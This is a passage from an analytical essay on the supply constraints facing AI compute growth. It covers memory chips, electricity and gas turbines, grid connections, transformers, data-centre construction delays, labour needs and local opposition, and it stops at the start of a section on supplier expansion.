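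In practice, reallocation will yield far less. IDC estimates that memory costs for phone makers had risen about 350% in a year by the third quarter, to 4.5 times their earlier level, and phone shipments had fallen 22%. That gives an elasticity of

ln 0.78 ÷ ln 4.5 ≈ −0.17

so each doubling of the memory price removes about 11% of phone sales. The response may grow as old stocks and contracts run out. It may also be smaller in bits than in phones, since most of the lost phones were cheap ones with little memory. Suppose all of AI's competitors for memory respond this way, AI buys half the supply and a 1% price rise brings 0.1% more output. AI companies would then have to push the price up by about 27% to get 10% more memory.

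In 2027, new production will give AI more additional memory than reallocation from other buyers. SK Hynix expects worldwide DRAM sales, measured in bits, to grow by roughly 25%. If all of that growth went to AI and other buyers cut their use by 12%, AI's supply would rise from 50% to 81% of today's output, or 1.6 times. The computing power added each year has been about 2.5 times the amount added the year before. To keep up that pace, AI companies would need to use about a third less memory for each unit of computing power.

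Nvidia is considering a cut of about that size, according to IT之家, and may build its Rubin Ultra processors with eight layers of HBM in each stack instead of twelve. Each processor would have a third less memory, so the same number of DRAM chips could supply 50% more processors. SK Hynix says that its newer DRAM chips hold more data per layer, which would offset much of the loss. Still, a processor with less memory can hold fewer long conversations at once. The world's total computing capacity could keep growing at its old rate while its capacity to serve long requests grew more slowly.

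### Slower models, Chinese suppliers and 3D DRAM

With ordinary DRAM instead of HBM4, expensive AI processors would sit idle while they waited for data, even on work that nobody needs quickly, such as tasks an agent completes overnight. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds four times as many bits as a wafer of HBM4, but HBM4 provides at least 20 times as much bandwidth for the same amount of memory, and so at least five times as much per wafer.

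Patel also doubts that customers want slower models. He estimates that Anthropic could already cut the price of Opus 4.6 four- or fivefold by running it at half speed on its existing chips, but it doesn't, because a task that takes an agent several hours would then take a day. Some customers may accept slower models if memory gets more expensive. That would save memory by letting more customers share each HBM-equipped chip, not by replacing HBM with ordinary DRAM. Ordinary DRAM is also scarce, partly because cloud companies are buying more of it for the general-purpose servers that AI agents use.

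Even without making HBM for American AI companies, Chinese memory makers could help by selling more ordinary DRAM to phone makers, which would let the Korean companies use more of their wafers for HBM. So far they haven't supplied enough to protect even China's own phone brands, as the steep falls at Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo show. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, Korean media reported in October that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were trying to secure server memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, in some cases until 2035. The three Chinese companies evidently don't expect Chinese suppliers to meet their needs soon.

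Three-dimensional DRAM could raise output much more. Manufacturers would build memory cells in layers on a single chip, as they already do with flash, and get far more bits from each EUV exposure. Patel thinks this is very likely to work, but not until the end of this decade or early in the next. Manufacturers still have to develop the technology and refit their fabs with a different mix of deposition and etching machines. It would therefore arrive too late to help with a tenfold increase in computing capacity by 2029, but it could supply much of the memory for a hundredfold increase in the 2030s.

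## Can electricity supply keep up?

In 2024 Epoch AI expected electricity to limit the largest training runs before chips did. It projected that American AI data centres could grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to roughly 30 by 2030. They probably passed 30 gigawatts in 2026. The AI Index put the world total at 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025. Patel says over 70% of AI data centres are in the United States, and he expected the country to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. Epoch AI had based its projection on forecasts by utilities and analysts, which it called arguably conservative.

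To get some of the extra power, companies have run servers on ship engines and searched aircraft graveyards for old jet engines. Like taking over a phone maker's wafers, this is fast, but the supply of old jet engines is limited.

### Energy, peaks and wires

A power system can fall short in three ways. Its plants may not generate enough energy over a year. They may generate enough over the year but too little in the hour of highest demand, such as on a very hot afternoon. Or the system may have spare power but lack the lines or transformers to deliver it to a particular site.

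American power plants had a combined capacity of around 1,200 gigawatts in 2023 but produced 477 gigawatts on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap exists because solar and wind farms depend on the weather, other plants are under repair, and some run only when demand peaks. An AI data centre that draws power day and night adds to both yearly electricity use and peak demand. If it can switch off or run on batteries during the hundred hours of the year when demand is highest, it can use almost as much electricity over the year without adding to the peak.

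The third limit is on local electricity supply. Until recently, the biggest industrial users, such as aluminium smelters, drew at most about a gigawatt at one site. Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre hub in the United States, had nearly 300 data centres in 2024, with 5 gigawatts between them. Some developers now request a gigawatt for a single new campus, a fifth of that total.

### What a tenfold and a hundredfold would draw

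Patel's ceiling for 2030 was 200 gigawatts of new IT capacity a year, if chipmakers used every EUV tool for AI. Cooling, conversion and transmission losses add 20–30% to what the servers draw. At 25%, with the servers running all year:

200 GW × 1.25 × 8,760 hours ≈ 2,200 terawatt-hours a year

The world generated about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and the total usually rises by 2–4% a year, or roughly 600–1,200 terawatt-hours. One year's new data centres would need about two to four times that increase, which is more than half of what the United States generated in 2023. The next year's new data centres would need as much again.

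If AI gets 30% of EUV exposures instead of all of them, its computing capacity grows by about 60 gigawatts a year. Each year's addition needs another 660 terawatt-hours of electricity, about what the world adds in a slow year. Actual use would be lower because data centres rarely run at full load. The Virginia utility Dominion has said that the data centres it serves use about 60% of their capacity on average, though AI sites probably run closer to their limits.

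The same arithmetic works for the stock. On current trends in computing capacity and chip efficiency, AI's power use grows 1.87 times a year:

| | Tenfold in 2.5 years | Hundredfold in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Power drawn by AI data centres at the end | about 142 GW | about 680 GW |
| Extra electricity per year by then | about 980 TWh | about 5,700 TWh |
| The same, as a share of world generation in 2024 | 3% | 18% |
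| Part of that added in the final year | about 580 TWh | about 2,800 TWh |

A tenfold increase over two and a half years would take between a third and two-thirds of the world's normal growth in electricity generation, which is a lot for one industry but not absurd. A hundredfold increase would need more new electricity in its last year than the world usually adds in two years, while demand from everyone else kept growing.

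The strain on supply also depends on where the data centres are. If the United States keeps 70% of AI data centres, its share of the tenfold increase will be about 78 gigawatts of continuous demand, or 16% of the country's average electricity output in 2023.

### Waiting for the grid

To get a connection, a developer asks the local utility or grid operator for a set number of megawatts at a particular site. Engineers then simulate the network with the site attached, on ordinary days, at peak demand, and with one line, transformer or power plant out of action. If anything would overload, they work out what the network needs, from a bigger transformer to a new high-voltage line. The developer receives an offer stating the connection date and cost, and pays a deposit. The grid company then gets permits, orders equipment and builds. Finally, it switches the site on, a step called "energisation".

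Applicants wait in a queue, because the engineers who study each project have to assume that the projects ahead of it will be built. When one of those drops out, a planned upgrade may become unnecessary, or the next applicant may have to pay for it alone. Either way, the engineers have to redo part of their work.

Britain's queue of contracted electricity demand grew from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem. About 315 data-centre projects account for 73 gigawatts of that, although Ofgem said at least 80 in a press release issued the same day as the consultation. Great Britain's total demand peaked at 45 gigawatts in 2025.

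Much of the queue is speculative, and Ofgem wants to shorten it by requiring deposits and proof of progress. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that 71 data centres, totalling around 20 gigawatts, or 44% of peak demand, already had a final investment decision. Projects wait up to eight years for a connection, according to WiredGov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (2026). The eight-year figure describes the longest waits, not the average, and seems to come from the data-centre industry, which has an interest in faster connections.

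The United States has no national queue for grid connections, and the wait depends on the utility and the upgrades a site needs. In PJM, a very large grid covering parts of the Midwest and the Northeast, a big data centre that wanted full service would probably have had to wait for every necessary upgrade to be finished, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. In December 2025 the federal energy regulator, FERC, told PJM to write clearer rules for data centres built next to power plants. One new option is interim "non-firm" service, which gives a site power early but lets PJM interrupt it when the network is under strain.

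In June 2026 FERC went further and ordered all six regional operators under its authority to defend their rules for large users or change them. It wants quicker studies, services for flexible users and clear terms for sites with their own generators. The operators had until 17 August to respond, according to the law firm Linklaters. FERC also gave them 30 days to explain how they would have enough generation for all these new customers. The orders do not apply to utilities outside the six regions, or to Texas, which runs its own grid.

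Faster studies save time, and may save years for a flexible site, though none of these measures builds new power lines. Based on the earlier figures, an idle month at a $35 billion site costs about $630 million. If the site stops for 100 hours a year, it loses about 1% of its computing time, worth about $86 million. One extra month of waiting with the chips already installed therefore costs as much as seven years of such interruptions. An owner should almost always take the interruptible connection, and use batteries or backup generators during interruptions if its customers can't wait.

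Patel thinks flexibility on this scale could free up about 20% of the American grid, or roughly 200 gigawatts. Grids keep that capacity for a few hours on a few days a year, and batteries or rarely used "peaker" plants could cover those hours instead. He admits that the regulation would be difficult. Another 200 gigawatts of constant demand would also raise average American output by 42%, from 477 to 677 gigawatts. Solar and wind farms can't produce more than the weather allows, so existing gas and coal plants would have to burn more fuel to supply most of the increase. Spare overnight capacity in Ohio also can't supply a site in Virginia if the transmission lines between them are full.

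### Turbines and the blades inside them

Most builders who need a lot of new, steady power choose gas. The cheapest large option is a combined-cycle plant, in which a gas turbine drives a generator and its hot exhaust makes steam to drive a second turbine.

The three main makers of large turbines have more orders than they can fill soon.

- GE Vernova (2026) had orders and reservations for 122 gigawatts at the end of September, up from 116 three months earlier, and expects at least 130 by the end of the year.
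- Siemens Energy expected its orders and reservations to reach 90–100 gigawatts by the end of September, according to S&P Global.
- Mitsubishi's backlog rose to 32 gigawatts from 23 in 2025, according to EUCI, which runs courses for the power industry.

That makes about 250 gigawatts, though Mitsubishi's figure appears to leave out reservations. Patel's interviewer recalled a SemiAnalysis estimate that the three could make 60 gigawatts a year. At that rate, the backlog would take about four years to build. The quoted waits are consistent with this. Utility Dive reports that Siemens Energy's lead times are now three years or more, and S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) reports that delivery times across the industry have stretched to five years.

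How many data centres could 60 gigawatts of turbines run? Patel says grid planners in PJM count on turbines for about 90% of their rated output and want roughly 20% more capacity than they expect to need. Including losses, one gigawatt of IT capacity requires

1.25 × 1.2 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.67 gigawatts of turbines

So the three makers' entire annual output would support about 36 gigawatts of IT capacity, and 200 gigawatts would take more than five times that output.

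AI won't get the entire output of gas turbines, but it can probably get more than it does now. Data-centre operators are about 20% of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*. This is a share of customers rather than gigawatts, and some of the utilities among those customers will be buying turbines to serve data centres. Other buyers are already giving way. A company in the Philippines sold the turbines it had bought for a mothballed project to American data centres, and gas-fired plants in Ohio and on South Korea's Jeju Island are years late, according to a Bloomberg column in The Business Times, *AI’s hunger for turbines is sucking in entire industries*.

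Gas turbine makers are expanding, but more slowly than AI's power needs are growing. Siemens Energy can make about 35 large turbines and plans to add capacity for 15 more in 2027. It is also raising its capacity for medium-sized turbines from 80 to about 100 by 2028. Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity for large turbines between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2030, according to ITHome's *三菱重工：美国 AI 数据中心需求推动燃气轮机订单创新高*, which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Doubling in six years is growth of 12% a year, compared with 87% a year for AI's power needs on the current trend.

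A shortage of blades may hold all three back. The first rows of blades in a gas turbine sit in gas hot enough to melt steel. Foundries cast each one as a single crystal of nickel alloy, because hot metal slowly gives way at the boundaries between crystals. Two American companies, Precision Castparts and Howmet Aerospace, control about 80% of the market for these blades, and they also supply the makers of jet engines. When Howmet had trouble with its blades in 2024, Airbus ran short of engines, which was one reason it cut its delivery target for the year by about 30 aircraft.

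General Electric, which now mainly makes jet engines, announced in September that it would pay $11.8 billion for Consolidated Precision Products, one of the few other suppliers. The purchase gives GE more control over its supply of blades but does not increase the world's supply. New capacity is more likely to come from companies such as DPC Holdings, a British foundry that raised $1 billion on the stock market in June. SpaceX plans to make its own castings equipment.

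### Transformers

Electricity travels long distances at high voltage, and a transformer has to lower the voltage before a data centre can use it. The biggest transformers weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order for a particular place on the grid. A site with its own power plant needs less of this equipment but still needs some.

Order books suggest a long wait for high-voltage equipment too. In October GE Vernova agreed to buy Trench, which makes high-voltage parts such as bushings, the insulated terminals that carry current into a transformer's metal tank. Trench has almost $5 billion of orders, about three and a half years of work at its annual revenue of $1.4 billion. Some of the orders are for the 2030s, according to The Daily Upside's *GE Vernova Places High-Voltage, $9 Billion Bet on Energy Equipment*. Siemens Energy's grid division had €51 billion of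 orders at the end of June. The company plans to expand its capacity for transformers and high-voltage switchgear by about 50% by 2030, or roughly 11% a year.

Data centre developers compete for this equipment with everyone connecting a wind farm, replacing an old substation or building a new line. AI companies can outbid many of these buyers, but if a utility can't get transformers for its own network, the data centres on that network have to wait too, however much they are willing to pay.

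### Patel's case that power is solvable

Patel thinks the turbine queues matter much less than people assume. Only three companies make combined-cycle turbines, but SemiAnalysis tracks more than 16 that make gas-powered generating equipment. Aircraft engines can be turned into generators. About ten companies make medium-speed piston engines, and some engine makers have spare capacity because the car market is shrinking. The cloud company Nebius is using ship engines at a Microsoft data centre in New Jersey. Bloom Energy makes fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it, and can expand production quickly. Solar panels and wind turbines with batteries are another option. Patel expects each of these sources to supply tens of gigawatts by the end of the decade, and all of them together to supply hundreds.

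Much of this equipment would stand next to the servers, behind the meter. Patel expects about half of new capacity to be built this way by the end of the decade, even though it nearly always costs more than grid power, because builders want to avoid permits and connection queues.

He doesn't think the extra cost of alternatives to combined-cycle plants matters. Combined-cycle plants cost around $1,500 per kilowatt, and the alternatives can cost as much as $3,500. But doubling the price of power raises the hourly cost of running an H100 only from about $1.40 to $1.50. When his interviewer brought up turbine blades with lead times beyond 2030, he said it was fine to be inefficient.

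These figures check out. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 with its share of the servers, network and cooling draws up to 1.7 kilowatts. At that draw, ten cents an hour works out to about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a plausible price for a large American user. An extra $2,000 per kilowatt for generators adds $3,400 per chip, which is 8 cents an hour over five years of continuous use or 2 cents over twenty, before interest. AI labs have paid up to $2.40 an hour to rent H100s, so they can afford the extra cost. The argument gets weaker if chips get cheaper. Patel puts energy at 10–15% of the cost of computing today but thinks it could reach 30% if Nvidia's profit margins fall.

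This shows that AI companies will outbid almost anyone for power equipment. It doesn't show that there will be enough to buy, and the news since Patel spoke in March is less encouraging. Kawasaki Heavy Industries, which makes small and medium-sized turbines, has orders for about the next five years. Shipyards are delivering vessels late because the makers of auxiliary engines are busy with orders for AI. The fallback options have started to run short too, before supplying anything close to hundreds of gigawatts.

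Solar power with batteries avoids most of these queues, since it needs no blades, engines or gas. But if panels in a sunny place average 25% of their rated output, one gigawatt of IT capacity needs about five gigawatts of panels, plus enough batteries for the night and some backup for cloudy weeks.

### Gas, permits and orbit

Generators beside the data centre still need fuel. Adding 60 gigawatts of IT capacity a year, all powered by gas at 50% efficiency, would raise the world's gas use by roughly 3% every year. The increase would be larger with smaller turbines and engines, which can need 50% more gas than a good combined-cycle plant to produce the same electricity. Moving the gas is also getting harder, because pipeline companies now have to order compressors up to 200 weeks ahead, compared with 40 weeks in the past.

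A data centre with a private power plant can still face disputes over grid costs and capacity. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its data centre in Pennsylvania, but two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the deal let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs. FERC has since also faulted PJM for not fully counting the demand of sites with their own generators when it planned how much generation the region needs, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*. Such a site could need grid power if its generators failed on the hottest day of the year, when other customers' demand is also high.

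Patel accepts that air-pollution permits are a challenge, and xAI struggled with them in Memphis. But he thinks the Trump administration has made them much easier to get and that builders can avoid most of the red tape in rural Texas, Wyoming or New Mexico. In November Christian Bruch, the head of Siemens Energy, which profits from the boom, said one had to ask whether some installations were a sensible way to generate power if they caused noise and pollution, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *4,1 Milliarden*.

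Elon Musk proposes avoiding permit problems by putting data centres in orbit, where sunlight is plentiful and there are no neighbours. Patel thinks this will make sense one day but not this decade. Power is a small part of the cost of computing, so free power saves little, and around 15% of newly installed Blackwell chips need reseating or returning for repair. Musk replies that chips rarely fail after an initial period. But getting them through that period before launch means testing them on the ground, taking the system apart, launching it and starting it again. If that takes six months, a chip with a useful life of five years loses a tenth of it, when computing power is scarcest. Large models also run across many chips, and laser links between satellites are slower, more expensive and less reliable than cables in a building. Above all, orbital data centres would need the same scarce chips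 as those on the ground.

### What money can fix

AI companies can afford expensive power, and they can mostly handle peaks in demand by buying batteries or accepting interruptions. They can also pay to get turbines ahead of other buyers. But spending more does much less to increase the number of turbine blades and transformers made in 2028, because that depends mostly on what suppliers have already decided to build. Companies also can't buy pollution permits, though they can pay for cleaner equipment or a site where permits are easier to get.

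Electricity supply can probably keep up with the next tenfold increase. AI data centres would need about 45 more gigawatts a year on average, and the United States alone was already adding about 25 gigawatts in 2026, counting losses. Turbines, engines, fuel cells, solar power and spare grid capacity could plausibly cover the rest together, though deliveries would be late at some sites and other people would pay more for electricity.

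A hundredfold increase in five years is much less plausible, because it would require adding more than 300 gigawatts in the final year. Supplying that from gas turbines, with the usual reserves, would take about seven times the 60 gigawatts that the three big makers can produce. Patel thinks the world could eventually add a terawatt of power a year, but the makers' current plans come nowhere near that by 2031.

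If chip production slows the growth of computing capacity, supplying enough power becomes much easier. If capacity doubles every year, a hundredfold increase takes about 14 times today's power. If it grows by 50% a year, chips have more time to become more efficient, and the same increase takes only 3.6 times today's power, or about 107 gigawatts in total. This assumes that chip efficiency keeps improving at the present rate.

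## How quickly can data centres be built, and by whom?

Chips and electricity add computing capacity only when a data centre is ready to use them. The fastest crews can finish a large building in about a year. A gigawatt site has several such buildings and usually takes longer. A tenfold increase in computing capacity would need dozens of sites under construction at once.

### From bare land to working servers

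A developer starts by securing land, a power supply and permits. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026) treats a project as speculative until it has at least two of the three. According to the same analysis, it can take more than four years from buying the land to delivering the data centre.

Construction crews first level the ground, pour foundations and put up the shell (the frame and roof). Electricians then install transformers, switchgear and backup power, and pipefitters connect the chillers and pumps. Technicians bring in racks of servers, cable them together and test everything under load.

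Much of this work can overlap. Experienced developers order transformers while they are still planning the site, and they fit out one building while the next is going up. At Abilene, the Texas site that Crusoe built for OpenAI, land clearing began at the end of May 2024. Oracle delivered the first server racks in June 2025, although interior work was due to last until September. The first building was fully operational on 26 September, according to Epoch AI. The research firm Cleanview reports in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* that the first two buildings took 12 months from the start of vertical construction, the fastest time it had measured. Thousands of people worked on them around the clock.

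The last stages are harder to speed up, because nobody can test servers without power and cooling. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and the first working servers, and more if the chillers or power equipment are late. A site that looks complete in a satellite photograph may therefore be half a year from running any servers.

### Planned and actual dates

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast when five American sites would pass one gigawatt of total power, including cooling. A year later, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and its companion directory gave the power available to those sites' servers. Total power is typically about 1.3 times server power.

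| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW in total | IT power, November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | passed around March |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | February 2026 | 946 or 1,246 MW | passed in June at the earliest |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | 636 MW | probably still below |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 676 MW | probably still below |
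| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | 824 MW | passed by November |

The dates in the last column are inferences. For example, at the end of May Colossus 2 still had less computing power than Prometheus, then the largest site with 760,000 H100-equivalents. Even that much computing power would draw well under a gigawatt on Colossus 2's chips, by either of Epoch AI's two power figures, so Colossus 2 had not yet reached a gigawatt. It therefore took at least 15 months to get there, while xAI had aimed for 12. Part of the shortfall at Prometheus arose because Epoch AI stopped counting several buildings that turned out not to be for AI.

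Most of these delays are measured in months. Epoch AI expected the first phase of Meta's Hyperion in January 2028 when it made these forecasts, and its June 2026 data gave the same date. But with more than a year to go, that is only weak evidence that the site will be on time.

New developers have had longer delays. DataOne planned to deliver 50 megawatts in four months at its first American data centre, which it was building in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it took ten or eleven months, because suppliers delivered late and the electrical and cooling work took far longer than building the shell. That was still very fast for the industry. Core Scientific promised CoreWeave 250 megawatts by the end of 2025, much of it in Denton, Texas, but missed that date after permit problems, bad weather and a redesign for Nvidia's new servers.

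Analysts and companies can disagree even on whether a site is late. In April 2026, the satellite-data firm SynMax doubted that more than one building at Shackelford County, another Texas site for OpenAI, would be ready that year, and thought 2027 more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle insisted that everything was on schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026). Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as delivery. The developer had promised to hand over the first building in late 2026, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projected that the whole campus would be running only in late 2028. Epoch AI also halved its initial April estimate of 0.6 gigawatts for Abilene after a post from Oracle implied that only 200 megawatts of server power was in use.

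### How many projects run late?

In the most widely repeated forecast for 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30–50% of the year's large data centres to be late because of power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition (Latitude Media, 2026). Developers around the world had announced 16 gigawatts of capacity for 2026, but only 5 were under construction in February. Building usually takes 12 to 18 months (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026), so most of the rest could hardly open that year. In 2025, 26% of 110 planned projects were late and another 10% quietly changed their dates (Semafor, *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages*, 2026).

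Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that Sightline counted announcements no serious forecaster would believe. One developer had promised 300 megawatts in 2026 from a project whose website had little more than a contact button. By their count, two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States. Over six months, their forecast of hyperscalers' North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and their forecast for rented data centres changed by less than 5%. A steady forecast isn't necessarily correct, and SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts. But the criticism of which announcements Sightline counted is sound, and Sightline itself found the worst delays among smaller and newer companies.

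Other evidence is mixed. SynMax estimated from satellite data that about 40% of American AI sites were at risk of finishing more than three months late. Construction Executive's *Power, People, Parts* (2026) reports that more than half of data-centre projects in 2025 were delayed by three months or more. But SynMax also found that the median time to bring a site online fell by five months in 2025, and that very large sites no longer ran later than mid-sized ones. In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Spending and Supply Chain Survey* (2026), the share of data-centre operators reporting no supply disruption rose from 23% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Projects can be built faster and still finish late if developers promise even shorter build times.

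A constant delay lowers capacity without slowing its growth rate. If AI's power use grows by a factor of 1.87 each year and every site opens four months late, capacity at any moment is 19% lower than planned. Delays that keep getting longer would do more harm, and a shortage of workers is one of their most likely causes.

### How many workers would it take?

More than 5,000 people worked at Abilene, a 1.2-gigawatt site. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel co-wrote, scales that up to 417,000 workers for 100 gigawatts. At that ratio, building 200 gigawatts at once would take 833,000 workers, slightly more than Patel's figure of 800,000 electricians in the United States.

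The figure of 800,000 electricians looks about right. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast of 81,000 openings for electricians a year and 9% growth over ten years. With 800,000 electricians, growth would account for about 7,000 of those openings each year. The other 74,000 would replace people who leave, or about one electrician in eleven, which is plausible.

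The comparison is misleading, though, because most of the people at Abilene were not electricians. CSIS estimates that each megawatt of data centre takes about five person-years of work, including 1,800 hours by electricians. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 0.9 person-years, or 18% of the total. Two hundred gigawatts would therefore need about 180,000 electrician-years, less than a quarter of the work American electricians do in a year.

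CSIS's estimate also fits Abilene. At five person-years per megawatt, the site needed 6,000 person-years. Spread over the 29 months from land clearing to November 2026, that averages about 2,500 workers, half the reported workforce. Different trades come and go, and a crew that finishes one building can start on the next.

The simple scaling also leaves out the power plants. CSIS estimates that building power generation takes six person-years per megawatt, and a gigawatt of servers needs about 1.67 gigawatts of turbines to cover losses and reserves. So the power plant could take 10,000 person-years, twice as much work as the data centre. Solar can take far more labour. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that a solar farm for one gigawatt of servers would need 30,000 workers if its panels turned with the sun, or a few thousand if they were fixed.

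These figures allow a rough estimate for the next tenfold. Earlier arithmetic suggested that about 60 gigawatts of new AI capacity in 2030 would deliver ten times the computing power added in 2026. If 70% of that is in the United States, as now:

| Added in the United States in one year | Data-centre workers | Power-plant workers | Electricians among the data-centre workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GW (2026) | 100,000 | 200,000 | 18,000 |
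| 42 GW (70% of 60) | 210,000 | 420,000 | 38,000 |
| 140 GW (70% of 200) | 700,000 | 1.4 million | 126,000 |

The country has about 8 million construction workers. The construction in the second row would occupy 8% of them, which is difficult but possible. The construction in the last row would occupy more than a quarter, and almost certainly couldn't happen with today's building methods. The figures in all three rows are probably too high, because they assume that developers build new gas plants for every site and learn nothing from repetition.

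CSIS's highest scenario requires only 140,000 additional skilled workers by 2030, but it assumes about 50 gigawatts of AI power demand by then, a level the United States could pass as early as 2027 at the current pace.

### Training, wages and rival builders

An electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years, about as long as the lead time of a leading-edge fab, so someone who starts now will finish in 2030 or 2031. Apprentices earn wages and do some of the work while they learn, but they need experienced people beside them. CSIS considers the shortage of instructors the worst constraint. An electrician with data-centre experience can earn $80,000–120,000 a year on site, while teaching jobs often pay $50,000–70,000. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of construction workers are over 55, and many retire before 60.

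The expected 9% growth in the number of electricians would add about 7,200 a year. Expanding data centres from 20 to 42 gigawatts over four years would take about 5,000 of them each year. Power plants and chip fabs need electricians too, and TSMC ran short of skilled construction workers in Arizona.

AI companies can easily pay construction workers more. At $100,000 per person-year, labour for a gigawatt data centre costs $500 million, about 1% of the $44 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the whole data centre, including its servers. Tripling wages would add a little over 2% to the total. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects electricians' wages to double or triple again and developers to recruit specialists from Europe. Developers can also fly crews to remote sites and house them there for three to twelve months.

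For now, many of the workers building data centres are coming from other construction projects. In a 2026 survey of contractors, 55% had seen a project other than a data centre cancelled, postponed or cut back in the previous six months, according to Construction Executive. These cutbacks free workers for data centres, but 42% of the contractors still reported delays because they or their subcontractors were short of workers.

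### Moving the work into factories

Dylan Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint", but he thinks factories will solve most of it. Workers on site now wire each rack, connect its cooling pipes and join up equipment from many suppliers. Factories could instead build complete cooling units and two-megawatt blocks that convert high-voltage electricity to the direct current servers use. A whole row of servers could arrive on one steel frame, already wired and plumbed, leaving the crew on site far fewer connections to make.

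According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, prefabrication became standard practice among leading American builders in the year to June 2026, long after it did in China. It reduces the skilled work needed on site and lets factory work proceed while crews lay the foundations. Occam Edge's *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma* estimates how much revenue delays postpone at a 500-megawatt campus. Its figures imply delays of about ten months for custom designs and two months for standardised ones.

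That estimate comes from a firm that advises on the problem, but it can be checked against the New Jersey site. DataOne used extensive prefabrication there, yet the work took more than twice as long as planned because parts arrived late and installation was slow. Prefabrication also needs factory workers, though the factories can be in Korea or Southeast Asia, where Patel expects much of the assembly to happen. Crews still have to lay foundations, install grid equipment and do the final testing on site.

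### Why old buildings stop being useful

Meta, like xAI with its first Colossus, saved time by reusing buildings. It fitted 129,000 H100s into existing data centres. Newer servers make this harder because their racks draw more power. Patel says a rack now draws 120–140 kilowatts and that Nvidia's upcoming Kyber design will draw almost a megawatt.

Nearly all that power turns into heat. If air warms by 15°C as it passes through, cooling a 130-kilowatt rack takes about 7 cubic metres of air a second. A one-megawatt rack would take 55, which is impractical for a single cabinet. Water can carry the same heat at about 24 litres a second while warming by 10°C, so the building needs large pipes, pumps and heat exchangers. It also needs heavier electrical equipment, because supplying a megawatt at 50 volts takes a current of 20,000 amperes.

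An empty factory can still provide the shell for a data centre, but an older data centre may need most of its cooling and wiring replaced. New buildings have a milder version of this problem because chip designs change during construction. Two former bitcoin miners, TeraWulf and Cipher, recently had to extend their schedules for sites meant for Anthropic, partly because Anthropic and its partner had changed the design, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*.

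### Who is refusing data centres?

More than 1,000 American communities tried to ban or restrict AI data centres in 2026, the same article reports, citing the Financial Times. At least 47 large projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked that year. By April, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills for a moratorium, or temporary freeze, on building permits.

Many of these measures have had little effect so far. Four Indiana counties enacted moratoria, but none had any data centres. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it, and the state had less than 5 megawatts of data centre capacity planned. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that developers who expect to lose a vote often withdraw and apply where approval is more likely.

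Data centres face local opposition even in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has about 233 data-centre buildings and gets roughly 39% of its budget from their property taxes. Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus there and planned four more buildings. In October it agreed never to build data centres on the land, after residents objected and the county disputed what the zoning allowed, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026). Google had to stop work on two sites in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review, according to The Week's *Data centers*.

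Project Jupiter, a planned 2.2-gigawatt site for OpenAI in New Mexico, shows how opposition can delay even a funded project with a customer. The developers planned two gas-fired power systems, each with emissions just below the level that triggers stricter rules. State regulators received about 7,155 comments and ordered a public hearing. Oracle then switched from turbines to cleaner fuel cells, but those still needed a new gas pipeline, and the state refused to let it cross public land. The site was originally due to be operating in late 2026, but SemiAnalysis now expects it to first receive power in 2029. In October Oracle gave formal notice that events outside its control might delay or cancel the project.

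Resistance seems to grow with the industry, though the number of disputes alone doesn't prove it, because more proposals would produce more disputes even if attitudes stayed the same. Nobody has published consistent figures over time for the share of proposals that fail. Loudoun's experience suggests that a community can tire of data centres even when it depends on their taxes. Larger sites also need more pipelines, power lines and permits, which gives opponents more chances to stop them.

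Patel's answer to local opposition, as to pollution permits, is to build in remote places that will allow data centres. That is probably enough for the next tenfold increase, but remote counties have few electricians, so the more often opposition pushes developers there, the more workers they will have to bring in and house.

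## Why do suppliers expand less than their customers ask?

Data centres are delayed partly because the makers of turbines, transformers and chips added too little capacity a few years ago. Many of those makers now earn record profits and could afford to build much more. But a new factory takes years to finish, and it could stand half empty if AI's growth merely slows.

### Why a slowdown hits toolmakers hardest

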